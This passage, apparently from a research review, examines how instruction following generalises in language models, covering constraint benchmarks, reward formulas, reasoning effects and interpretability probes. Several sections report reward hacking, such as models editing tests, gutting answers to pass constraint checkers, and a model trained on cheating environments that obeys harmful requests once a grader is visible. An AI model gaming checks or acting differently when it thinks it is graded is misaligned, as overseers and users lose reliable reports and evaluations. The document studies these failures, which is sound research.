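Like seeking reward, however, doing what the instruction asks earns reward on every kind of task, as long as the graders check for it. The prediction is therefore as compatible with (a) as with (c). Varied training should eliminate narrow rules such as "reply in English", but may leave both general strategies in place. Which one becomes more common depends on how common each was at the start and on how often graders reward something other than what the instruction asked for. Real graders do this regularly, for instance when a program passes its tests only because the model edited them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*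 adds that strategies closely related to reward-seeking are comparably plausible, so a test for reward-seeking alone could miss them.

### Good behaviour that spreads, and where it stops

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train truthfulness, fairness, awareness of risk and similar traits in realistic situations. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* that adding a small share of this data to the usual training improved results on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and sycophancy. Training on health data alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health, such as those for cheating. The new model was as easy to steer with helpful instructions as before and harder to steer with harmful ones.

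This is good evidence that desirable behaviour learned in one field carries over to others, but weaker evidence about why. A reward-seeking model that guessed what the benchmarks were checking would also have improved, and the resistance to harmful prompts fits either explanation. Repeating Højmark and colleagues' experiment on models with and without this training would help settle the question.

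How trained behaviour generalises may depend more on whether the model can see that it is being graded than on the subject of the task. The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Richard Qi and others at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily on other graded tasks. On requests with no sign of grading, it was no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that they would grade the response and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.

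Whether (a) or (c) fits this model depends on the context. It followed ordinary instructions and kept to its limits when nothing suggested a score, but pursued the score when something did. Such a model's behaviour when it expects a grade, as on a recognisable benchmark, could therefore be a poor guide to how it treats users in ordinary conversations, and vice versa.

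## Tests with unseen output constraints

Output constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, make it easy to test whether a model follows instructions it wasn't trained on. Researchers can invent constraints that are unlikely to be in any training set, and a short program can check many of them without a human judge.

### How a program checks a constraint

Suppose a user asks for a poem that mentions the word "abrakadabra" at least three times. The checking program splits the response into words and passes it if at least three of them are "abrakadabra". It checks nothing else, so it would also pass a response containing only that word three times.

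A program can also be too strict. If the user bans commas and the model begins with "Sure, here is your poem", the response fails even if the poem has no commas. Benchmarks therefore often report two scores. Strict accuracy counts only responses that pass as written, while loose accuracy also counts those that pass once the program has removed the first or last line or some formatting marks.

### IFEval's 25 constraints and IFBench's 58

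IFEval has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints built from 25 templates, such as "at most N sentences". By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Developers often made training data by attaching IFEval's own templates to other requests, so a high score might reflect little more than practice with those 25 templates.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* introduced IFBench to test models on unseen output constraints. Valentina Pyatkin and her co-authors wrote 58 new constraint templates, some based on constraints users had tried with chatbots. They added these constraints to requests from real, unpublished conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. The benchmark has 300 prompts, each with one or two constraints.

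Tülu 3 8B, trained with the open recipe described earlier, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. But they had also chosen IFBench's new constraints to be challenging, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, so Tülu 3 8B's gap of more than 50 points reflects difficulty as well as novelty.

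### Training on other constraints

The researchers then studied which training helps with unseen constraints. They wrote another 29 templates for training, which they called IFTrain, and kept them separate from the 58 in the test. They attached constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to ordinary instructions and trained several models by reinforcement learning with GRPO. A response to a prompt with $n$ constraints earns

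$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

where $v_i$ is the checking program's verdict on constraint $i$, and the multiplier $m_i$ and weight $w_i$ set how much that constraint counts. If all the multipliers and weights are 1, a response that meets three of five constraints earns 3. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the response answers the request.

Training with several constraints per prompt worked better than training with one. Training prompts with up to five or six constraints gave the best results, even though the test prompts had at most three. Adding more of IFEval's own templates to the 29 new ones raised scores on IFEval but made less difference on IFBench.

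Another experiment used the same templates in training and testing but changed the numbers. For example, the limit in "at most N sentences" was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. Models trained this way did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did as well as those trained on the test's range, or better. The models had partly learned particular values instead of a rule with a variable, as in the card game where models kept counting a king as 10.

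The researchers also left whole categories of constraint out of the training data. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered IFEval scores the most, while leaving out letter case or formatting constraints had little effect. Skill with case and formatting may transfer easily from other constraints, but the model also had less left to learn about them. Before this training, it already met 94% of formatting constraints and 83% of case constraints, compared with 69% of length constraints.

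In a comparison of training methods, GRPO scored 89.7% on IFEval, while direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, scored 79.7%. On IFBench, GRPO scored 30.6% and DPO scored 29.3%, a difference of about four prompts, so this experiment provides little evidence that GRPO generalises better to new constraints.

### What the gains cost

The table shows the main results, with AlpacaEval 2 as the measure of general answer quality.

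| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B before its final reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B as released | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Constraint training with a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base model, constraint training only | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

The paper's introduction gives the trained Tülu model's IFBench score as 45.9, but its tables give 44.6. One of the tables lists 45.9 for a different model, so the figure in the introduction may come from the wrong column. Either way, training on other constraints substantially improved performance on unseen ones. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one to three points, but the AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third.

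Quality falls because the task and the constraint conflict. For example, a user might ask for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. A good recipe needs to repeat words such as "the", so the model must either write a worse recipe or break the constraint. Many models favour the task, but those trained on constraints tend to favour the constraint. In an extreme case, a trained model was asked to solve a problem about a flower shop's profits, include certain words and highlight some sections. It repeated the required words in bold and did not attempt the problem.

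As a remedy, the researchers added a reward model. A response that earned any reward from the checking programs got an extra point if the reward model scored it above a threshold, and otherwise lost half a point. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score. The paper calls the resulting loss in constraint following slight, but the model's gain over its starting score on IFBench was only 4.5 points, instead of 19.

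In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found the same conflict in much newer models. They had three language models rate how well responses to IFBench prompts answered the underlying request. Models that met more constraints tended to give worse answers, although all of them answered well when the constraint was removed. When asked to include exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro responded with little more than "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the check but scored 2.00 out of 10 for answer quality. Its response to the request alone scored 9.33.

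Yoon and colleagues explain what the usual reward omits with Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, a constraint $c$ and a response $y$,

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

The checking program replaces only the first factor, whether the response meets the constraint. The second factor is how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. Directly rewarding this likelihood led models to repeat predictable phrases. So before training, the researchers had the model write one response with the constraint and one without it, and measured how likely each was given the request alone. During training, a compliant response earned a small bonus if its likelihood fell between these two values, and no reward at all if it was higher than both.

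They compared this method, CALIF, with ordinary constraint training on five versions of small open models. The table gives the averages.

| Training | IFBench constraints met | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Ordinary constraint training | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

In both studies, less than half of the gain on unseen constraints remained once training also protected the quality of the answer. This suggests that part of what transferred to new constraints was a strategy of satisfying the check at the expense of the task. That would be another case of hypothesis (c), where the feature that usually accompanies following instructions is passing the program's check. The smaller gain doesn't prove that the rest came from neglecting the request, because CALIF withholds the reward from some compliant responses, which may slow learning.

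Models can also give poor answers without any such training. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports tests of two ordinary instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, under simple bans, for example on commas or the word "the". They obeyed 94% and 96% of the time on average, but the quality of their compliant responses fell sharply. Llama did worst when colons were banned, obeying 66% of the time, because it often wrote headings such as "Step 1:". That looks more like a habit than an inability to avoid colons.

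### A missing skill or a failure to generalise

A low score on IFBench could come from a failure to generalise or from a missing skill, such as counting. Calculating an elicitation score would require knowing how well a model does after training on the 58 test constraints themselves. The IFBench paper does not report this, but some of its results give evidence about the cause.

The trained Tülu model improved unevenly. Its score rose from 7% to 48% on constraints about individual words and from 35% to 64% on formatting, but only from 45% to 53% on counting. Since none of these constraints were in its training data, the first two gains suggest that the model had abilities it wasn't using, or that practice with related constraints taught it new ones. A missing skill better explains the small gain on counting.

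A trained version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9% on IFBench when the request and constraint came together, but 71.7% when it had to rewrite a finished answer to meet the constraint. Many of its failures on the ordinary test therefore seem to come from having to write the content and obey the constraint at the same time.

Some failures clearly don't come from missing skills. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports how often models met individual constraints. When told to structure the body of a text into lists using dashes, Llama 3 models complied at least 97% of the time, Qwen3 34% and DeepSeek-R1 7%, though DeepSeek-R1 can surely write a dash. The paper concludes that instruction following is not a single ability, since models' compliance varied widely from one constraint to another.

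Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how failures build up as constraints are added, a problem already visible in InstructGPT. She tested 15 models with 36 types of constraint and up to 12 constraints per prompt. The share of individual constraints that the models met was close to

$$72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

where $k$ is the number of constraints in the prompt. With eight constraints the formula gives about 41%, but the models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, staying above 50% until it had seven constraints. Twelve of the 15 models had fallen below 50% by three.

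Vasileva's programs also gave partial credit. A 48-word response to a 50-word target fails but scores about 0.96. A large gap between partial credit and the pass rate suggests that a model understood a constraint but couldn't keep to it. These gaps were larger for constraints that a model must track throughout a response, and performance on those constraints also fell most when she added others. Asking the models to plan first didn't help, and letting them correct themselves or try five times helped them meet only one or two more constraints. These results suggest that the models had limited skill in carrying out instructions they had understood.

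She found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all of them is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. Her totals suggest that this isn't true of every model. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of individual constraints and met all the constraints in 22.4% of prompts. These figures can match only if the model nearly always met either every constraint or none. That may mean that many of its answers were missing or cut off, which has little to do with the constraints.

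### Constraints that need a judge

A simple program cannot check most of what users want, such as a schedule that fits around everyone's holidays or a letter that is firm without being rude. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write requests of this kind, each with 10 to 40 separate criteria for a language model to judge. The experts first restated what the user really wanted. For instance, if someone who is fluently summarising a Spanish economics article asks for help with their Spanish, a list of beginner's vocabulary should not count as help.

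The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these examples, using the share of criteria met as the reward. On requests left out of training, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. The model also improved on two benchmarks from other teams, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests multi-turn conversations. The largest gain was in remembering earlier instructions during a conversation, from 23.6% to 45.7%, although every training example had a single turn. The researchers suggest that keeping track of many demands takes the same skill whether they arrive together or one by one.

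This is some of the best evidence that training on constraints can improve instruction following more widely, but it comes from a single training run. The researchers read samples from before and after training and saw no general decline in quality. They work for Surge AI, whose experts wrote the data, so replication by others would be useful.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, also included the content of the response in the reward, but generated their data automatically. In most of their tasks, the model writes a document from an outline and each constraint applies to only one section, such as a requirement to write the history section in German. Their programs and judge check only that section. Automatic generation sometimes produces odd combinations of constraints. In the paper's printed example, a section in German must contain the English word "tournament" at least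 three times.

The strongest models handled constraints on single sections well. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on these, but only 0.71 on tasks without an outline, where fewer constraints applied to the whole response. Kimi K3 scored 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. But the much weaker GPT-5 nano also scored 0.71 on tasks without an outline, so those scores probably don't reflect ability alone.

Goldstein and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on their data and on IFTrain, and tested both on other benchmarks.

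| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on IFTrain | Trained on LIFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each copy improved mainly on tests that resembled its training. On the last two benchmarks, which neither training set was built to match, the LIFT data raised scores by less than a point and IFTrain lowered them slightly. The copy trained on IFTrain also began to write much shorter responses, with the median falling from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. The main advantage of the LIFT data in this experiment was that it avoided these harms. Transfer between the two kinds of LIFT task was stronger. Training Qwen3-32B only on constraints for whole responses raised its score on sectioned documents from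 0.691 to 0.798, and training it on both kinds raised the score to 0.919.

It isn't clear why Mehta and colleagues saw so much more transfer to AdvancedIF. Their criteria came from experts, but they also started from a newer model that reasons before answering, and the two studies seem to have scored the benchmark differently, judging by their baseline scores.

### Meeting constraints by copying

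Another common way to produce constraints is to have a language model extract them from an existing article. The tested model then has to write an article that meets them all. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026) point out in *UNSPECIFIC* that the model can take a shortcut by copying each constraint with small changes. For example, "Begin by describing high schoolers walking out of class across Alaska" is already nearly the opening sentence.

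They made copying harder by extracting only constraints that two similar articles both satisfied. The Alaskan example became a requirement to open with students taking part in a protest. They then replaced constraints that an article met by chance when its writer had seen only the main task. With both changes, GPT-5 Mini met 78.2% of constraints on news articles, down from 89.7%.

The researchers summarised each article to a quarter of its length and checked the constraints again to find out whether the model had worked them into the substance of the article. On news, Claude Sonnet 4.5 met 85.2% of the more general constraints in full articles but 22.7% in the summaries. GPT-5 Mini fell from 78.5% to 36.1%. The researchers interpret such drops as a sign of superficial compliance.

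Their appendix suggests a simpler explanation for much of the drop, which is that short texts may not have room for all 39 constraints. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 Mini met 80.8% of constraints in full news articles and 38.5% in summaries, but only 41.5% in articles it wrote short from the start. Llama-3 8B's results better support the researchers' view, because it met 21.3% in short articles but only 6.9% in summaries of its long ones. The summary test therefore seems more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much of their compliance is superficial.

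### Scores of leading models in 2026

IFBench scores have risen considerably since mid-2025. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, ranks Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute that created IFBench, listed scores for other leading models. The table shows some of these scores alongside results from two of the tests described above.

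| Model | IFBench | All of ComplexConstraints' criteria met | All of Vasileva's constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% | 16.9% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 40.4% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 38.7% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% to 58.6% | 33.6% | 49.6% |

The rankings differ sharply between tests. Grok 4.20 leads this group on IFBench, but on the expert-written requests it meets all the criteria half as often as Claude Opus 4.7. The model versions and settings differ somewhat between tests (the ComplexConstraints result is for a beta version of Grok), but probably not enough to explain the reversal. Another possible reason, suggested by Yoon and colleagues' results, is that a model can lose points on IFBench by prioritising the request over the output constraints.

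IFBench's constraints and checking programs have been public since 2025, as has IFTrain, so a high score in 2026 is weaker evidence that a model can handle constraints it has never seen. Ai2 quotes Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis, who thinks progress has been uneven because training on code and tool use rarely makes models better at following complex instructions. If he is right, that is evidence against instruction following being a single general ability that any training would strengthen.

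### Reasoning training and compliance

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them to do so on problems with checkable solutions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that this training can make models worse at following instructions. The researchers added one to three constraints to each of 420 mathematics problems and tested 23 reasoning models. The best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints on 50.71% of the problems.

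They also trained models themselves. The table shows what happened to Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | All constraints met | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Imitating another model's long reasoning | 7.86% | 23.10% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.48% | 28.39% |

The training rewarded or demonstrated correct answers regardless of constraints, so it did not reinforce the model's tendency to follow them. The three other models they trained started at or below 10% and lost only half a point to two points.

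Longer reasoning was associated with lower compliance. When Fu and colleagues capped responses at about 1,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, a small model met all the constraints 19.05% of the time, compared with 14.29% under a cap of 8,000, though it was worse at mathematics with the shorter cap. They suspect that the model loses track of the constraint as the reasoning grows. When they tested this by repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all the constraints 59.29% of the time, up from 43.81%, while its share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The model was therefore able to follow at least some of the constraints it had originally missed.

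These experiments don't separate the effect of training a model to reason from the effect of having it reason before a particular answer. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, isolated the second effect by testing the same models on IFEval with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 3.5 points in five Qwen3 models, but stayed level or rose by up to 3.3 points in four Hunyuan models.

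The average changes were small because larger gains and losses partly offset each other. In the Qwen3 models, reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or planning across the whole response, and lowered it by 8.5 points on those that require an exact form, where one stray character is a failure. Senthil Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason to doubt the pattern, but it also appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Part of the loss came from changes in answer length. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the loss on exact form was only about two points.

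Reasoning can help with constraints that need some working out. *ImpRIF* (2026) reports that explicit step-by-step reasoning made models better at following complex constraints that the prompt leaves implicit. In the IFBench experiments, base models trained to reason about constraints scored 47% to 54% on unseen constraints, while already tuned models reached about 45%. The base models could also write much longer responses in training, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference. Reasoning training that never rewards compliance seems to weaken it most.

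Instructions about how to reason are further outside the usual training data. *ReasonIF* (2025) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, such as to use a certain language or stay within a certain length. Every open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell on harder problems. Training that scores only the final answer does not reward following these instructions, so the result suggests that learning to follow instructions in the answer does not by itself carry over to the reasoning before it.

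Targeted training can improve compliance with reasoning instructions. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026), researchers edited reasoning only as much as needed to satisfy an instruction, then trained models on the result. The models became much more compliant, including on new prompts and on three kinds of reasoning instruction absent from training, with limited losses on other tasks. GRPO with a direct reward for compliance helped far less.

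## Evidence from inside the models

Jan Leike asked on Twitter why InstructGPT follows instructions in other languages. Some people on an internet forum did not expect him to find this surprising. Their explanations imply different things about what researchers should find inside a model.

One reply was that following instructions is a natural category with only one obvious extension. Just as a system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, a model that learns to do what English speakers ask should also do what Chinese speakers ask. The writer admitted that this might be hindsight. The reply also leaves out another possible extension, "do as asked, but in English", which is how InstructGPT sometimes behaved. If the reply is right, a model should contain some representation of "do as instructed" that stays the same across languages and tasks.

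Another reply was that RLHF mostly changes circuits (groups of components that work together on a computation) that are language-neutral, while language-specific circuits continue to translate into and out of them. This predicts language-specific processing near a model's input and output, with shared processing in between. It doesn't predict a general representation of obedience, because a model could have separate circuits for summarising and answering questions, each working in every language but sharing nothing with the other.

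The first reply also appealed to "natural abstraction", the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the world is structured that way. A sceptic objected that they couldn't derive the result from this idea, so the phrase might name the result without explaining it. The idea also doesn't specify what to look for in a network. The sceptic wasn't surprised by the transfer, since earlier models had learned to translate mainly from separate texts in each language rather than from paired translations.

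### How researchers trace a computation

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer reads and adds to. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often has several unrelated functions.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a more readable substitute for its neurons, made of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features influenced each other and the output. The substitute only approximates the model, so they treated the graph as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the activity of features in the original model.

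In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas appeared to activate features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model therefore used an intermediate representation of the state, though the graph also contained a more direct route to the answer.

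Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as selected successes. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, although these patterns determine how information moves between tokens. This matters for instructions because a model can only follow an instruction if information about it reaches the response.

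### Content that languages share

The same study looked at one prompt in three languages. Willison (2025) reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the model used similar circuits for all three. In a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ht0324 adds that the language-specific features were often near the input and output, and that the language-neutral ones were more abstract. The second forum reply predicted this arrangement.

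*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found shared features for grammar in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B using sparse autoencoders, another way of breaking activations down into features. The same features often represented concepts such as number, gender and tense in many languages. When the researchers removed only the multilingual features, classifiers that had identified these concepts fell to near-chance accuracy across languages. The researchers could also alter a model's translations by changing these features.

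*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models trained on different proportions of English developed shared circuits even when no language dominated the training data. This suggests that the shared features are not simply English features that other languages pass through. Intervening on a small set of features in the final layers could also change the language of the output.

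If InstructGPT worked in a similar way, that would help explain its English replies to Swedish and German prompts. It could have processed the request correctly and worked out a suitable response, then selected the wrong language at the end. Nobody has published a test of this in InstructGPT itself.

Models can also lose information when turning it into output, as Chirkova and Nikoulina's model may have done with the rules of American sports. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which a model retrieved the right fact in its middle layers but then failed to express it in the target language.

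They then trained two models on the same factual questions in 12 languages. OLMo-2 7B had been pretrained mostly on English, and Qwen-2.5 7B on a more multilingual mix. Supervised training raised accuracy in the better-resourced languages by 4.1 points for OLMo and 6.9 for Qwen. But the share of facts answered correctly in all 12 languages barely changed for OLMo (1.7% to 1.8%), while it rose from 5.3% to 8.7% for Qwen. The researchers suggest that training in one language helps others only where the model's representations are already partly shared between them. This fits the language-neutral account, although the two models differ in many ways besides their pretraining languages.

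### Why some measures of sharing mislead

Many studies compute a single score for how similar a model's activations are across languages, rather than tracing circuits. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) compared four such scores on 21 base models with up to 14 billion weights. They also fine-tuned each model on English data for five tasks, such as reading comprehension, and tested it in other languages.

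| Score | What it measures | Correlation with transfer |
|---|---|---|
| ILO | How often a token's nearest neighbours come from other languages | 0.90 |
| ANC | Whether individual neurons respond alike to a sentence and its translation | 0.84 |
| GMM dominance | How often a token fits another language's cluster better than its own | 0.52 |
| CKA | Whether sentences that are close together in one language are close together in another | 0.14 |

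The disagreement comes largely from anisotropy, the tendency of a model's activations to point in nearly the same direction. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, even though they are opposites in the only respect in which they differ. In the models that Holmström and colleagues tested, random pairs of activations had average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99, so a high similarity between French and English may mean very little.

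Another problem with GMM dominance is that it first discards the directions in which activations vary least. In every high-scoring model, this left only two dimensions out of a thousand or more. A classifier identified the language no better than chance from those two dimensions, but with 96% to 99% accuracy from the discarded ones. The models therefore still represented the input language, but in directions the score ignored. The score also made the representations of XGLM, a multilingual model, appear as little shared across languages as those of the mostly English OPT, although XGLM transferred much better.

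ILO was the only score that still predicted transfer when the researchers compared models within the same family. This result is a correlation, and the transfer tasks were mostly classification and question answering, so it doesn't show that sharing causes instruction following to transfer.

Holmström and colleagues also found that tuning can change how much a model shares across languages. In the smallest BLOOM model, ILO rose from 0.25 to 0.37 after the multilingual tuning that produced BLOOMZ, but it changed only modestly in larger models. The forum reply's assumption that language-neutral circuits exist before tuning seems less true of the smallest model. Because the tuning was multilingual, the result may not apply to English-only tuning.

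### A direction that predicts compliance

All this evidence concerns content, such as the meaning of a sentence or a fact about a place. A model could represent content the same way in every language and still have no general representation of following instructions.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, looked for such a representation. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether the response would comply with an instruction. A linear probe of this kind computes

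$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a direction that the probe learns and $b$ is a constant. A higher $s$ means that compliance is more likely.

The probe's AUROC is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model followed the instruction than to one where it failed. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88 on tasks absent from the probe's training data, but only between 0.50 and 0.56 on types of instruction absent from that data. For example, a direction learned from instructions about keywords might still work when the request changes from a letter to a blog post, but it would be almost useless for an instruction about length.

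This is evidence against a single natural category, at least one represented as a direction that a linear probe can find. The model might still have a general signal that is harder to read, or the probe might have learned something specific to its training instructions. Heo and colleagues' other findings support the second explanation. The direction was related more closely to how a prompt was phrased than to how hard the task or instruction was. Moving the activations along it improved compliance only slightly.

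### Steering a model towards an instruction

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, gave each instruction its own direction. They took requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" and made a second version of each that also asked for, say, JSON, a structured data format. For $N$ such pairs, they averaged the difference in activations at the last token of the prompt:

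$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i^{+} - h_i), \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ comes from the prompt with the instruction and $h_i$ from the one without it. Mass Mean Shift, the method for tuning reward models, uses the same kind of subtraction.

To steer the model on a new prompt, they added $c\,u$ to its activations at one layer, usually with

$$c = \bar{z} - h \cdot u$$

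where $\bar{z}$ is the average value of $h^{+} \cdot u$ on prompts that contain the instruction. If that average is 8 and the new prompt gives 3, then $c$ is 5, which raises the new prompt to 8 as well. The model therefore gets the typical internal effect of an instruction that the user never wrote.

The researchers tested four small instruction-tuned models on format instructions from IFEval. With no instruction in the prompt, the models complied about 10% of the time by accident, for instance when a response contained no commas. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, compliance was 60% to 90% before steering, and steering noticeably improved it in two of the four models. As the weight on a direction for brevity increased, one model's plot for a film shrank from 324 words to 23. Steering occasionally made a model repeat itself or produce nonsense, but on average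 it reduced answer quality about as much as writing the instruction in the prompt did.

The failures reveal more about what these directions contain. When Stolfo and colleagues added a direction made from instructions to avoid a word, the model became more likely to use that word. They made the word less likely by subtracting a direction made from instructions to include it. The original direction evidently represented the word more strongly than the instruction to avoid it. Steering also did little to make the model end with a particular sentence, probably because averaging over many different sentences removed the one that the user wanted.

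The direction for answering in German made the tokens "die" and "im" more probable, and the one for JSON did the same for an opening bracket. The direction for Urdu made "Islam" and "Pakistan" more probable, which are associated with the language but are not Urdu text. Much of what a direction adds therefore seems to be content that typically goes with an instruction. A model steered towards lower-case letters writes in lower case without following an instruction, so successful steering is weak evidence of a general representation of obedience.

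Stolfo and colleagues also transferred directions from the tuned versions of two Gemma 2 models to the base versions. These directions improved the base models' compliance, and in the 2-billion-weight model they worked better than the base model's own directions. A base model can therefore act on such a signal without tuning, which supports hypothesis (b), that tuning gets the model to use what it learned in pretraining. The result in the smaller model suggests that tuning also made the signal clearer there.

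*SAIF* (2025) takes a related approach, steering with features from a sparse autoencoder, and finds interpretable features involved in processing instructions.

### One mechanism or many

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) tested whether models have a universal mechanism for satisfying constraints. They used nine tasks, including writing a sentence of a given length, producing JSON, avoiding a word and writing a positive or negative review. For each task, they trained a probe to tell responses that satisfied the request from those that didn't, and they also trained a general probe for all nine. The models were tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B.

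The general probe never matched the best accuracy of the specialised ones. Specialised probes mostly transferred poorly to other tasks, though Llama's probe for topic did well on sentiment and on avoiding a word. The researchers then removed from the activations everything that one task's linear probes could use, and measured the damage to another task's probe as

$$\text{drop} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - 0.5}$$

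where $A$ is accuracy. A fall from 90% to 70% gives 0.5, meaning that the probe lost half of its advantage over guessing. Large drops were rare and often went in only one direction. Removing the information used by the general probe did little harm to most of the specialised ones. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that instruction following is a coordination of many language skills. This agrees with the behavioural results in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, which also found that some instructions help one another while others conflict.

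The experiment's design weakens this conclusion. Every prompt in the JSON task asks for JSON, so a probe can succeed by recognising JSON rather than compliance. Such a probe would fail on other tasks even if the model had a general signal for compliance. A check by the researchers partly supports this concern. In Qwen, ordinary text with no instruction often activated the probes' directions more strongly than the test responses did, though this was much less of a problem in Llama. A better test would put the same text after two instructions, only one of which it satisfies. For example, "The sky is blue" satisfies a request for four words but not a request for five.

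Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that probes performed at chance before the response began and at 85% to 95% during it. They interpret this as a sign that models monitor constraints while writing and don't plan for them. But they collected the responses in advance, from several models and from existing texts, then ran them through the models they were studying. A model's activations before a response can't reflect whether a text from elsewhere will be correct, so chance performance at that point was expected and is weak evidence about whether models plan.

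Lindsey and colleagues found direct evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans for one constraint, rhyme. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line, and changing them at that point changed how the line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

Other experiments looked at how a model processes an instruction. In *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025), a prompt lists mango and iron, followed by an instruction to name the fruit. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "fruit" with that of "metal" at different layers. When they did this at a layer after the model had processed the instruction, it still answered "mango". *Instructions Shape Production of Language, not Processing* (2026) found that changing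 an instruction had little effect on the task information in the tokens of the text being evaluated, but a substantial effect on that information in the answer's tokens.

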